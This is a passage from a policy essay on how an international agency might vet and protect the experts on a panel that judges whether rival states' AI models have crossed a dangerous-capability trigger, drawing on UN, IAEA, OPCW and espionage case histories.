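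NATO's experts could inspect Estonia's system because Estonia wanted to join and had promised to defend the people inspecting it. An American inspector in Beijing would want to know how Chinese investigators detect a hidden relationship or a false career. China would reasonably fear that the CIA would use the answer to prepare its own agents, and the United States would have the same fear about Chinese inspectors. The two countries could still usefully compare written standards, such as how many years an investigation covers, but this would not show whether the vetting works, since Estonia's standards also looked sound on paper.

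A state can punish its own nationals for stealing other people's secrets only if its law makes that a crime. Estonian law made it one, and Simm went to prison partly for collecting documents that belonged to Estonia's allies. A treaty could require the United States and China to pass similar laws. Both might then willingly prosecute someone who sold a transcript to a criminal gang, but few people would expect either state to prosecute an assessor who had obeyed that state's intelligence service.

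Lobjakas (2009), in *Estonia, NATO Weigh Damage Done By Russian Mole*, lists lost reputation and credibility among the harms Estonia suffered from certifying a traitor. The Estonian Security Police believe that the quick conviction improved their standing with partner services. That belief serves their interests, but it may be right. Either way, Estonia needed its allies' secrets and protection, so it had good reason to repair the damage. China and the United States have much less intelligence cooperation to lose. A treaty could penalize a state by suspending its right to certify assessors after a proven betrayal. The state might accept that penalty for a sufficiently valuable secret, and it would probably dispute the proof.

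A treaty could supply some of what is missing between the two countries, including written standards, new criminal laws and a penalty for bad certificates, but it could not make either government want to catch its own spies.

### Clearing allies and leaving rivals out

Allied governments could start by accepting each other's clearances. The international network of AI safety and security institutes began work in November 2024 with members from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The institutes share testing methods, and several have jointly tested AI models and published the results. The British and American institutes have worked together more closely. In late 2024 they tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published joint reports on them.

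Exchanges of this kind do not require a common clearance if they cover only methods, scores and summaries. Institutes may share more sensitive results in private, particularly the British and American institutes, whose governments have exchanged intelligence for decades. There is no public sign that the network as a whole shares hazardous transcripts or accepts a common certificate for its staff.

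The institutes could agree to accept clearances from one another's states. NATO's certificates would not be enough because Australia, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea are outside the alliance, but NATO's conditions for outsiders offer a model. However, even a trusted outsider is not allowed to see information marked ATOMAL, which covers nuclear secrets. If the institutes made a similar exception for pathogen transcripts and elicitation methods, their staff could not share the evidence that would decide a trigger dispute, even though they could share almost everything else.

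A shared clearance would still be useful if the United States announced that a model had crossed the trigger. Canadian and Japanese assessors could read the file and correct an honest mistake before the United States asked China to stop training. Chinese officials would probably give these assessors' agreement limited weight, since Canada and Japan are American allies. They might find an assessor from Kenya or Singapore more convincing, but both countries are among the members that NATO's system does not cover.

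### Two certificates for each assessor

The alternative is to keep rival states in the system and require two certificates for each assessor. A Chinese biologist would need one from China, based on an ordinary background investigation, and one from the United States, stating that a search of its own files had found no reason to exclude her. For an American biologist, the United States would do the background investigation and China would search its files. Each government would contribute what it knows without having to accept the other's judgement.

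The Chinese certificate could expose a criminal record, a false degree or links to a terrorist group. The American one might reveal that the biologist had worked for a Chinese military laboratory under another name. Neither is likely to catch a new agent sent by China, because her own government would certify her and the Americans would have nothing on file about her.

Suppose that all 200 hostile candidates in the targeted pool of 1,000 from the earlier invented example work secretly for their own governments. Home authorities certify all 200 and wrongly reject 5 percent of the 800 honest candidates, or 40 people, so the hostile share rises from 20 percent to almost 21 percent. Suppose the rival then uses its files to identify one in five of the hostile candidates, and wrongly excludes 5 percent of the remaining honest ones. That leaves 160 hostile and 722 honest candidates with both certificates,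 so about 18 percent are hostile. A panel of twelve chosen at random from them would have about a 91 percent chance of including at least one hostile member, compared with 93 percent if nobody had checked anyone.

Those rates are guesses, and the result would be much better if the hostile candidates worked for criminals or a third state, because the home government would want to catch them. Two certificates would therefore be a sensible protection against outsiders, but the agency would need other ways to stop the two rivals from using the panel to spy on each other.

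The second certificate should also require very little information from the candidate. American officials could search their files using her passport number, a photograph and a list of past employers. If they demanded the full questionnaire, she would have to tell a rival intelligence service about her debts, her foreign contacts and the relatives it might threaten.

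## Protecting assessors from control by their home governments

A government that vets an assessor also learns how to put pressure on her. It knows about her debts and her relatives, it may decide whether she gets the job, and it can punish her when she comes home. In the invented case, if one of State B's biologists concludes that State A's model has crossed the trigger, B has to stop training, and B's officials may know that she contributed to that outcome. The United Nations has had rules against this kind of control since 1945, but the United States and the Soviet Union both evaded them during the Cold War.

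### The UN's rule against taking instructions

Article 100 of the United Nations Charter (*Chapter XV*) forbids the Secretary-General and the staff to seek or receive instructions from any government. It also commits member states not to try to influence them. Article 101 lets the Secretary-General appoint staff under regulations set by the General Assembly. It makes efficiency, competence and integrity the most important consideration in hiring, and asks the UN to recruit from as many parts of the world as possible.

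An AI agency could copy both articles almost word for word, but most of the trouble has arisen in situations they don't cover. They don't regulate what a government does before its national joins the UN or after she leaves, and they give her no remedy if the government breaks its promise.

### The American loyalty board

In 1952 a US Senate subcommittee questioned American employees of the UN about communist ties. Trygve Lie, the first Secretary-General, dismissed about 20 who had relied on their constitutional right not to answer. A commission of jurists advised him not to employ any American whom he had reasonable grounds to suspect of espionage or subversion against the United States, and thought the US government should supply the information. President Truman set up a system for supplying it in January 1953.

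The Office of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 10422* (1953, with later amendments) sets out how the US vetted Americans working for the UN. The UN sent the State Department the name of each American it employed or was considering hiring. Officials searched the files of the FBI, military intelligence and other agencies. If they found anything derogatory, the FBI conducted a full investigation. A loyalty board, added in June 1953, then offered the person a hearing and decided whether there was "a reasonable doubt" about their loyalty to the US government. The Secretary of State passed the board's opinion to the UN. Other international bodies could join the system by agreement.

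The opinion was formally only advice, and the US government accepted in the order's preamble that the Secretary-General alone is responsible for choosing staff. Some international bodies treated the process as binding anyway. Luther Evans, the American head of UNESCO (the UN's educational and scientific agency), refused to renew the contracts of several American employees who would not cooperate with the board.

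Staff tribunals ruled for the employees in many of these cases. In 1953 the UN's Administrative Tribunal, which heard staff disputes, awarded a total of $179,420 to eleven of the Americans the UN had dismissed. The United States opposed payment, and the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the Assembly could refuse to pay. The Court advised in July 1954 that it could not. In October 1956 the Court also confirmed that the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which heard UNESCO staff cases, had been entitled to rule on the complaints of four UNESCO employees.

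After these rulings, Lie's successor, Dag Hammarskjöld, chose to pay compensation rather than take back the staff whom the tribunal wanted reinstated. An assessor who lost her seat on the fifth of the panel's 21 days would get even less from a ruling a year later, because the panel would have reached its verdict without her.

### What the American courts objected to

The loyalty programme ran for three decades before American courts ruled on it. In *David Ozonoff v. William P. Berzak* (1984), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit held that the government could not apply the order to people seeking work at the World Health Organization (WHO). Ozonoff, a doctor, had gone through a full FBI investigation in 1970 for a six-month appointment and wanted to work there again without another one. The court noted that the order counted political advocacy as possible evidence of disloyalty,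 so anyone hoping for a WHO job might avoid lawful opinions and associations. WHO apparently had no agreement on such checks with any other country.

William Hinton, a farmer and author of books on China, brought the case that ended the programme more broadly. He had advised a UN grasslands project in Inner Mongolia in 1980, 1981 and 1982, with a new loyalty clearance each time. In 1983 his clearance did not arrive, the UN's food agency did not hire him, and he returned to the project as an employee of the Chinese government. The delay lasted about 20 months, and the reason for it remained in dispute. In *Hinton v. Devine* (1986), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania struck down the whole order and barred the government from enforcing it.

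The number of dismissals understates the programme's influence. The District Court cited testimony to Congress that by 1963 only one person had lost a job on loyalty grounds, a count that evidently leaves out Lie's dismissals. According to the same testimony, international bodies had in many cases declined to hire someone for that reason. The board could also send damaging information to an employer before the candidate had a hearing, and a candidate who never got an offer might not learn why.

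In Hinton's case, the government argued that an international body might put a disloyal American on a "balanced" team and wrongly assume that he represented American interests. That argument would probably come up again over an AI panel, but Article 100 forbids UN staff to represent their countries. The trigger panel has three assessors from each rival so that both governments will believe the result, and each government will be tempted to treat its three as delegates.

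### Soviet staff on loan

The Soviet Union did not need a loyalty board for its citizens at the UN because it chose all of them itself. The fullest description of the selection process is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Soviet Presence in the U.N. Secretariat* (1985), which American intelligence agencies wrote for the committee. The Foreign Ministry nominated candidates, the KGB investigated them and the Communist Party's Central Committee approved them. Candidates did not apply to the UN themselves. Those approved joined on secondment, so they remained employees of the Soviet government.

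Once abroad, Soviet employees of the UN answered to the Soviet mission, their country's diplomatic office at the UN. The mission instructed them, reviewed their UN work and evaluated their performance. They had to report every contact with a foreigner. They also handed their whole UN salary to a clerk at the mission, who paid them 10 percent more than a Soviet diplomat of the same rank earned. The Senate committee's report estimates that the Soviet government gained about $20 million a year this way, or roughly $26,000 per employee.

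American estimates of how many were spies differ, partly because they count different groups:

| Whose estimate | Share or number | Group counted |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence agencies, in the Senate report | About one-fourth intelligence officers | Soviets in the UN Secretariat |
| Senator William Roth | 200 spies | All 800 or so Soviets employed by the UN |
| FBI, as told to the Heritage Foundation | About 30 percent KGB officers | Soviet UN employees |

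Roth's figure, published in the Los Angeles Times' *200 Soviets on U.N. Staff Are Spies, Report to Say* (1985), seems to be a quarter of the total. The report counts 773 Soviets across the UN system in 1984, but only 469 of them worked for the UN itself rather than for its agencies, and a quarter of 469 is about 117. None of these estimates comes with a method that an outsider could check, and all come from the Soviet Union's main adversary. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, also wanted tighter limits on Soviet staff. The system of control matters more for an AI agency than the exact share, because the Senate report also states that every Soviet employee had to help the KGB on request.

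The International Atomic Energy Agency had 69 Soviet employees, more than any other agency in the Senate report's count. The report describes them using the agency's libraries, computers and research offices to collect Western technology. It gives no example of one passing on a confidential inspection finding, but American agencies may not have caught anyone or may not have wanted to publish the case. It also acknowledges that the Soviet Union and the West both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. A rival state might likewise want an AI agency to succeed and still use its nationals there to collect elicitation methods.

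Arkady Shevchenko, the most senior Soviet official at the UN and an Under-Secretary-General from 1973, began passing information to the CIA in the mid-1970s, while still in his post, and defected in 1978. According to the New York Times' *Spying at the U.N* (1985), he wrote in his memoir that every Soviet citizen who took the UN oath had to commit perjury. Shevchenko had reasons to make his former employers look bad, but his account agrees with the intelligence agencies' description. His case also shows that an official can escape his home government's control without becoming independent, since an official who works for Washington instead of Moscow still takes instructions from a government.

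Washington's response affected honest and dishonest employees alike. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet Espionage at the United Nations*, the Roth-Hyde Amendment extended the travel limits on Soviet-bloc diplomats to UN staff from the same countries. The Los Angeles Times had reported that the UN would regard such limits as a breach of a 1947 agreement. A Soviet employee who wanted to be independent would then have faced both control by his own government and suspicion from the host country.

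### Yakimetz loses his post

Vladimir Yakimetz tried to stay at the UN after breaking with the Soviet government. He had worked there since 1977, first as a reviser of Russian translations and then as a programme officer, and his last contract described him as on secondment. According to the official summary of his case by the United Nations (1987), he learned from his department head on 8 February 1983 that the head planned to request an extension of his contract. Yakimetz applied for asylum in the United States on 9 February and resigned from Soviet service on 10 February.

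The UN let Yakimetz's contract expire in December. A senior aide to the Secretary-General told the New York Times that an extension had needed Soviet consent and that "the Soviets refused". The UN later maintained that it had given him reasonable consideration for a career post, as its rules required, and its tribunal accepted this.

In 1987 the International Court of Justice decided by 11 votes to 3 that the tribunal had made no error of law relating to the Charter. The Court saw its task as reviewing the tribunal's reading of the Charter, not retrying the case. It also accepted that nothing in law prevented the UN from giving Yakimetz a career post. The Soviet Union therefore had no formal veto over a new appointment, but Yakimetz still had no job at the UN.

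Schwebel (1987), the American judge on the Court, thought that the UN had not considered Yakimetz for a permanent post at all. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Schwebel* points out that the UN barred Yakimetz from its buildings until his contract ended, even though his performance ratings were excellent. The UN wanted to avoid disruption over a man at the centre of a dispute between two member states. It also never answered his January 1984 application for a permanent post. Schwebel's criticism is persuasive on these facts, since a December 1983 letter had given the secondment as the reason for not sending Yakimetz's name to the appointments board.

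An AI agency could easily use the same excuse. If B's biologist applied for asylum during a trigger dispute, B would denounce the panel. Keeping her out of the building would look like the quickest way to calm things down, but it would also remove the assessor B most wanted off the panel.

### Three Chinese reporters and the president of Interpol

The UN's tribunal ruled more firmly on secondment a few years later. The United Nations' *Administrative Tribunal judgement no. 482* (1990) concerned three Chinese employees, Rong Qiu, Kefu Zhou and Jiping Yao, who produced word-for-word records of meetings. Knox notes in *Qiu v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* that the UN had offered them five-year contracts in 1984, just after they finished a UN training course in Beijing. Their letters of appointment described them as "on secondment from the Government of China". All three had very good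 ratings, and the UN had promoted them.

The tribunal found that this was not genuine secondment, despite the wording of the letters, and that the UN should have properly considered the three for career posts. They had no previous jobs from which to be seconded. The distinction would matter to an AI agency recruiting young specialists straight from university, because a government could otherwise gain a say over their contracts by inserting one phrase.

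A home government could go further and imprison a national who holds an international post, as China did with Meng Hongwei. Meng became president of Interpol, the international police organisation, in 2016 while remaining a vice-minister of public security in Beijing. In September 2018 he travelled from France to China and disappeared. Chinese authorities announced in October that they were investigating him, and Interpol accepted a resignation in his name the same day. A Chinese court later sentenced him to 13 and a half years in prison for bribery. His wife, who called the case political, received asylum in France with their children.

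Meng was an elected official, not an employee of Interpol's secretariat, so he was not meant to be independent in the way an assessor would be. The bribery charges may have been true, and there is no public evidence that China was punishing him for a decision at Interpol. But any Chinese scientist considering a seat on a trigger panel would see that a prominent international post had not protected Meng once he was in China.

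### Five safeguards and their limits

Direct contracts would address the problem that Yakimetz had. If the agency employs all assessors itself and bans secondment, it can renew their contracts without any government's consent. However, some of the best people on dangerous pathogens work in government laboratories and would not resign for a temporary post. The ban would also prevent the agency from borrowing national experts at short notice, which the UN did for its inspections in Iraq. Direct employment did not protect the Americans whom Lie dismissed, because their own employer gave in to a member state. An AI agency would therefore also need a rule that its head cannot remove an assessor during a dispute without a tribunal's approval, given within days.

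A rule that assessors may accept pay only from the agency would stop open subsidies from their governments. The Soviet case shows that a government can also make staff hand over their salaries. An employee who does so depends on her government for her living expenses, whatever her contract says. The agency could forbid such payments and ask to see bank records, but it would struggle to trace cash, or a flat that the government lends to her brother.

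The promise of a good job at home can influence an assessor as much as pay. Soviet staff rotated between UN posts and related ministries, so their careers depended on officials in Moscow. A ban on returning to government service for, say, five years would reduce that dependence. A ban covering every state employer would be far too broad, because many biologists work at public universities and would be left without work. It should cover ministries, the armed forces, intelligence services and any laboratory with an interest in the assessment's outcome, and the agency should compensate people who lose work because of it. The rule suits permanent staff much better than experts on call, few of whom would accept a five-year restriction for 21 days on a panel.

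Relatives are harder to protect. When Shevchenko defected, Soviet officials took his wife back to Moscow, where she died within weeks. The authorities called it suicide, but he believed the KGB had killed her. The agency could arrange for an assessor's partner and children to live near its headquarters, with a right to stay after she leaves the job. It cannot move everyone she cares about, because her parents might not want to leave, or the home government could refuse them passports. The agency should therefore tell candidates plainly whom it cannot protect, and let them withdraw without giving a reason.

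Asylum is the last resort for an assessor who cannot safely go home. The host state has to grant it, which is a problem if the host is a party to the dispute. If Yakimetz had been judging an American AI model, Soviet officials would have said that his new residence permit was a reward for his vote. A headquarters in a third country would make asylum less suspicious, especially if the host promised in advance to consider an application from any assessor who feared punishment. Applying should not disqualify an assessor from the panel, but the agency would still have to ask whether she had accepted money or instructions from the host, because Shevchenko's case shows that this can happen.

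The agency could also make it harder for governments to know whom to punish by publishing the panel's reasons without names and keeping individual votes secret. This works only when the result leaves some doubt about how each assessor voted. If all twelve assessors agree that country A's model has crossed the trigger, country B knows how its three nationals voted.

### When a state wants to check its own people

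States can reasonably object that they cannot be expected to expose secrets to people they have not checked. The American courts did not reject that principle. The District Court complained that the loyalty programme covered every employee regardless of duties and that the government had not identified any sensitive posts. It left open the possibility of a narrower programme with a clearer purpose. A trigger panel would be a much better candidate for such a programme than a grasslands project, because the panel's members would read the kind of material that justifies vetting.

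However, the argument is weaker than it sounds when the home state makes it. In the invented case, most of the secrets belong to A and its company, so A has good reason to want checks on B's biologists, but B exposes few of its own secrets by letting them serve. B can legitimately worry that a biologist who once worked in its biodefence programme might reveal what she learned there. It can warn the agency about that risk, and its secrecy laws still apply to her. Neither A's concern nor B's requires B to approve her opinions or decide whether she keeps her seat.

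Home governments could still supply information without choosing the panel. The agency would send B the candidate's name and ask for evidence of crime, false identity, espionage or dishonesty, but not for an opinion on her loyalty. She would see any allegations, as far as secrecy allowed, and answer them before the agency decided. If B had not replied within 60 days, the agency could go ahead without it, so a delay like Hinton's would not work as a veto. A government could still refuse to let her travel, or invent an allegation the agency could not disprove.

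The United States would probably accept these terms more easily than China would, because American courts have rejected broad loyalty tests and Americans can usually take international jobs without permission. A state that controls its scientists' passports and careers can block an unwelcome candidate for the panel before the agency learns of her. Recruiting some nationals who already live and work abroad would reduce that control, but their home government might complain that they no longer understand or represent the country.

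## Vetting by the international body itself

An international agency could investigate its own assessors instead of relying on their home governments. A candidate would not have to hand her bank records to a rival state, and no government could remove her by withholding a certificate. But the agency would have no police, courts or intelligence files. Existing inspection bodies are only a partial model, because their public rules cover in detail who may read secrets and what they must keep confidential, but give much less detail on how to investigate those people's backgrounds.

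### What an agency can learn without police

With a candidate's consent, an agency can carry out much of an ordinary background investigation. It can ask a university to confirm her doctorate, call her former supervisors, question her for a day and require bank statements as a condition of the job. Scientists are easier to check than most people because a biologist with 20 years of publications has left a record of laboratories, grants and co-authors. An impostor would struggle to invent that record, but checking it would not reveal that a real biologist had secretly agreed to help a government.

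The agency cannot search a home, compel a witness to talk or make a bank reveal an account that the candidate left off her form. If she lies, it can dismiss her but not prosecute her. It can ask for a police certificate, but a state that wants to place an agent can issue a clean one. It also has no way to know if someone she meets regularly is an intelligence officer. The spies Herman Simm and Rainer Rupp had Estonian and West German clearances. Simm was exposed by a handler and Rupp by captured Stasi files, and an agency would have had neither source.

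The agency's vetting should therefore be fairly good at finding fake qualifications, financial problems and conflicts of interest, but poor at finding a well-hidden relationship with a foreign intelligence service.

### Secrecy duties at the IAEA

The IAEA has sent foreign inspectors to states' nuclear plants for decades. Aparo's *Meeting the challenge of nuclear verification* counts more than 900 people from 95 countries in the agency's safeguards work, which checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Any state that allows inspections must accept that some of these people come from countries it distrusts.

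Article VII of the IAEA's Statute covers hiring in very general terms that closely follow the UN Charter's. Paragraph F repeats the Charter's ban on outside instructions and also bars staff from disclosing industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn through their work. The article expressly counts guards as staff, which is sensible because a guard may know who visited a file room and when.

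Under an IAEA safeguards text reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), employees may share confidential information only with the Director General and with colleagues the Director General has authorised to have it for their safeguards duties.

The agency had to strengthen this system in the 1990s, when it sought wider access to information and sites under a new agreement, the Additional Protocol. The IAEA's Board of Governors wanted strict confidentiality rules to accompany the new powers, so Article 15 of the protocol requires a "stringent regime" for protecting secrets, with provisions on handling information, conditions of staff employment and suspected breaches. The Board endorsed the main document in March 1997 and later adopted a supplement.

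The IAEA's *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021) contains a letter from Iran, which has complained for years about leaks. The letter is one party's argument, but it is a convenient public guide to this regime because it quotes the rules at length. A state may ask the agency to classify a document as safeguards confidential, and the agency then needs that state's consent to declassify it. If Iran considers a plant's design especially sensitive, inspectors must be prepared to study it on Iranian premises instead of taking a copy to Vienna.

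The letter also states that departing staff affirm they have no confidential safeguards material and promise never to pass on what they learned or use it for private advantage. An agency can partly check the first promise by searching its own records for missing documents, but it has no comparable way to check what a former inspector says in private conversation.

Some states will show IAEA inspectors classified material on these terms. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulation *Access by representatives of the International Atomic Energy Agency* requires licensed companies to let an inspector see national security information relevant to a visit, provided the inspector has the right credentials and the commission has authorised the disclosure in writing. This is a useful precedent for a trigger panel because the US government decides on access for a named person and a particular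 purpose. But the state that owns the secret makes the decision, so State A could use the same arrangement to keep State B's biologist from seeing the decisive transcript.

### How the OPCW controls access

The OPCW's public rules are more detailed. The *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, part of the Chemical Weapons Convention, requires a written description of every post that specifies how much confidential information its holder needs. Managers must consider how well employees have protected confidential information when assessing their performance.

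The annex permanently forbids staff to disclose confidential information, even after they leave. It also requires each employee to sign a secrecy agreement, but that agreement covers only their employment and the five years afterwards. Five years may be enough to protect a factory's customer list, but an AI transcript that corrects a step in making a pathogen could stay dangerous for decades. The trigger panel's secrecy agreements should therefore have no expiry date for that kind of material.

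In its policy on confidentiality, the OPCW (2017) sorts secrets by the damage that disclosure could do.

| Level | Damage from unauthorised disclosure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW RESTRICTED | Prejudicial to the treaty or to a state's or company's interests | General reports on verification |
| OPCW PROTECTED | Possible substantial damage | Initial inspection reports |
| OPCW HIGHLY PROTECTED | Serious damage | Samples from an inspected site |

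Access to confidential information depends on a person's duties, and senior rank alone gives no right to it. For information at the highest classification level, a manager must authorise access in writing, case by case. The secretariat keeps a register of staff who regularly see confidential information about each state and records each time someone opens a physical file. Outside experts can also get access if the Director-General or a delegated senior official approves it and they are bound by a secrecy agreement.

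The annex gives states at least 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to see confidential information about them. That gives states time to check the employee's name against national files, much as American and Soviet officials could under the INF Treaty. The notice period is also longer than the trigger panel's entire 21 days, so a panel that copied this rule would have to notify states before any dispute began.

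### What the public rules leave out

In the OPCW annex, "clearance" means permission to see certain information. Unlike a British or American clearance, it does not mean that anyone has investigated the employee's past. Neither the annex nor Article VII of the IAEA Statute prescribes a background investigation. The OPCW policy requires staff selection to take account of the need for integrity, but its rules on staff duties and access set no test for integrity.

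An outsider therefore cannot tell from these texts whether either body calls referees, asks for police certificates, looks at bank statements or gets help from the host country's intelligence service. Both may do some or all of these things under internal instructions. The OPCW policy refers to a separate confidentiality manual and to directives from the Director-General, which might contain such details.

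There is a reasonable case for keeping some vetting methods secret, because a hostile candidate could rehearse for them. But a trigger panel needs to be more open than the OPCW, since one of its verdicts could stop a rival's most valuable research programme. It could publish its criteria, the types of record it checks and the number of people it refuses, but keep secret its interview questions and its methods for spotting false documents.

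The more international version of an AI treaty has the same gap. Article XIII of the draft on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the new agency's own officials evaluate AI models at its facilities or at monitored computing centres. The parties may learn which tests took place and receive a summary of the results. A note to the article quotes the IAEA's secrecy duty, but the article contains no rule on vetting. Governments that see only a summary must rely heavily on the people who wrote it, so good vetting matters more in this design than in one where each side sends its own inspectors.

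### The intern with a Brazilian passport

In April 2022 a man calling himself Viktor Muller Ferreira flew to the Netherlands to start an internship at the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. He had Brazilian papers and a master's degree from Johns Hopkins University. The Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD, had identified him as Sergey Cherkasov, an officer of Russian military intelligence. Dutch authorities refused him entry and sent him back to Brazil, where a court convicted him of using false documents. The ICC had opened an investigation into war crimes in Ukraine only weeks before he arrived, so Russia had a reason to want an agent there.

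The court had accepted him under his false name, so any checks it made had not exposed him. It is less clear what those checks were. Employers often vet interns less closely than permanent staff, and the court may have done the same. A call to Johns Hopkins would have confirmed his degree, because he had earned it.

The weak point in Cherkasov's cover was his early life. The AIVD released a written cover story, apparently by Cherkasov himself, with an invented family history and childhood memories. An investigator who asked for the names of school friends, teachers and relatives, and then found them without his help, might have noticed that nobody remembered him. That takes days of work in another country, and few employers would do it for an intern.

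The case shows that a state may spend a decade preparing an agent for this kind of post, and that an intelligence service may hold the decisive information. Some people cite it as proof that international bodies cannot vet people, but one failure is too little evidence for that, and nobody knows how many impostors other bodies have turned away at the application stage.

### When the host country has taken a side

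The agency's host country will influence vetting even if the treaty gives it no role, because it issues visas, watches foreign intelligence officers on its territory and receives warnings from its allies. After the Cherkasov case, the agency would be foolish to refuse this help, but depending on it would be risky if the host is allied to one party in a trigger dispute.

In a hypothetical pool of 100 candidates, ten secretly work for State A and ten for State B. The host is A's ally, and its security service, partly with A's help, identifies five of B's agents but none of A's. The agency removes those five, leaving ten agents for A and five for B among 95 candidates. Secrets are a little safer, but two-thirds of the remaining agents now work for A, so the panel's verdict could be more biased than if the host had not helped with vetting.

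If the Netherlands turned away a Chinese biologist just before a dispute over an American model, Chinese officials would probably assume that Washington had arranged it. The AIVD, the Dutch intelligence service, might be unable to prove otherwise without exposing a source. If the international agency were based in a country close to Beijing, American officials would have the same suspicion when an American was turned away.

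Choosing a neutral host would ease the suspicion but wouldn't solve the problem by itself. The host's intelligence service might know less, since small services rely heavily on tips from larger partners, and those partners have their own interests.

The agreement with the host could instead treat the host's security service as a source of evidence. The host would tell the agency what it suspects and how confident it is, and the agency would decide whether to appoint the candidate. If the host refused someone a visa, it would have to give at least a summary of its reasons to a small committee that includes people from third states. In an emergency the host could still stop a suspected intelligence officer at the airport, as the Dutch did, but the agency would appoint a replacement of the same nationality so that the host could not change the panel's balance by refusing entry.

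### Screening by nationality or by ties

The simplest way to keep B's agents out would be to exclude B's citizens. American export law often does something close to this. It treats a US company's release of controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export to that person's country of nationality. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) argues that AI companies should give more weight to what an employee has done and whom she deals with. It appeared after the US Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June.

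The article's main precedent is section 126.18 of the American rules on arms exports, under which nationality alone does not bar an employee from seeing controlled material. The employer can rely on a clearance from the host government or screen the employee for "substantive contacts" with certain countries. These include regular travel there, continuing contact with their agents or citizens, and business or financial ties.

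Just Security would also match the depth of vetting to the harm each person could do. Most employees would need only a check of their legal status and a search of official lists. Anyone who queries unreleased models or runs biological or cyber tests would also have their foreign contacts reviewed more closely. The few who could copy a model's weights or switch off its safeguards would get the most rigorous vetting, with a detailed questionnaire and continuing checks. This approach fits the trigger panel quite well, since a statistician who checks the scores needs less scrutiny than a biologist who reads complete transcripts.

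Two invented candidates illustrate the difference between vetting by nationality and vetting by ties. Dr Lin is a Chinese citizen who has worked in Geneva for 15 years, has no income from China and visits her parents there every other summer. Dr Reed is a Canadian citizen whose consulting firm earns half its revenue from a Chinese state laboratory. A rule barring Chinese citizens would exclude Lin and admit Reed. A review of their ties would raise serious questions about Reed and some about Lin's parents, whom Chinese officials could threaten to put pressure on her.

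The American test would help Lin less than it first appears, because "continuing contact" with a country's citizens would include phoning her mother. Almost anyone who grew up in China would have such contact, so an agency that copied the wording without limits would in effect be screening by nationality. It should ask narrower questions about who pays the candidate, whether she has promised anything to a government, whether she has concealed a relationship, and who could be used to put pressure on her.

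Ties are also harder to establish than nationality, which is normally printed in a passport, and an agent will hide the ones that matter most. But nationality can be faked too, and Cherkasov's false one would have satisfied a rule that excluded only Russians. Screening by ties is the better choice for an international panel because it catches people like Reed and leaves the agency with experts from both rivals, though it requires investigators who are prepared to check the answers.

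American law could still prevent some assessors from seeing the evidence. The article warns that a biological or cyber evaluation might release controlled information to whoever runs it, even when the model is not controlled. It adds that arms-export rules have a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals, and that companies may have to exclude them from some weapons-related tests. If A were the United States and B were China, B's three assessors could pass every check and still be unable to read the evidence lawfully. The treaty and A's legislation would have to create an exemption for approved assessors before anyone relied on the panel.

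### A vetting unit for the twelve assessors

An independent vetting unit would investigate candidates for the agency and recommend whether to approve them. It should be separate from the officials who run the panel, because they will be under pressure to fill seats quickly. The design proposed below borrows from the rules of existing bodies, none of which is known to have such a unit.

The treaty would oblige every member to answer within 60 days when asked whether a candidate's birth record is genuine, whether she has a criminal conviction, and whether she has worked for the armed forces or an intelligence service. The unit would put these questions to every country where she had lived for more than a year, and compare the answers with what she and her former colleagues told it. If a state did not reply, the unit would record the gap and decide how much it mattered.

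Each candidate would disclose her income, debts, property and consulting work for the past five years, and supply bank statements. She would also declare any shares in AI companies, which might tempt her to favour one verdict. Staff would update their declarations every year. The unit could ask a candidate's spouse for the same information, but the spouse might reasonably refuse, and the candidate might then have to withdraw.

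**Interviews.** Two investigators of different nationalities would question each candidate, and at least one of them would speak her first language. Investigators from the rival states, A and B, could both join the part about her scientific career. Only investigators from third states should ask about debts, affairs and relatives, because the answers would help either rival recruit her. For the same reason, the unit should keep its files on computers with no outside connection and destroy most of the personal detail once it has decided.

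The unit would approve a candidate under written criteria if it had established her identity and career and found no serious dishonesty and no undisclosed loyalty, payment or pressure that could affect her work. It would not refuse a candidate solely because of her nationality, political opinions or relatives abroad. Protecting political opinions would prevent a repeat of the American loyalty board.

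**Reasons and appeal.** A candidate the unit rejects should be told why and be able to respond. A California law similarly lets job applicants request a copy of certain outside investigators' reports. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a US Senate committee that the law can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment should not be shared with the candidate. Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation.

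That solution would not work for the panel if the recommendation came from a rival government. The unit could give the candidate a summary and let an independent lawyer with access to the full file argue her case. An appeal board of three people from third states would decide within 15 working days. It should uphold a refusal that rests entirely on one government's secret allegation only if it has seen the evidence and finds it convincing. Some real spies would probably get through, but without that rule any government could remove an honest assessor by making up an allegation.

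The investigators also need vetting. The agency could vet the first group using home-state certificates, searches of both rivals' files and the host's advice, and then require two investigators to agree on every recommendation. A hostile intelligence service might still place an agent in the unit, and that one agent could learn the weaknesses of every assessor. The agency should therefore limit each investigator to a few candidates and have a colleague from another country review a sample of closed cases.

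To measure how well the unit works, a trusted outside group could send it a few volunteers posing as applicants, with invented jobs or hidden debts, and count how many it caught. This would test the unit's ability to detect lies, an ability no existing body has publicly demonstrated. It could not show whether a truthful candidate would later betray the panel.

### How many investigators, and how long

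The figures in this part are planning estimates and do not come from an existing agency. They assume that the unit needs 60 approved experts who could be called on in a dispute, and must investigate 80 candidates to find them.

| Task | Estimated hours per candidate |
|---|---|
| Questionnaire and publications | 10 |
| Requests for records and follow-up | 40 |
| Finances | 20 |
| Interviews with the candidate and six others, including travel | 60 |
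| Written recommendation and second review | 30 |
| Total | 160 |

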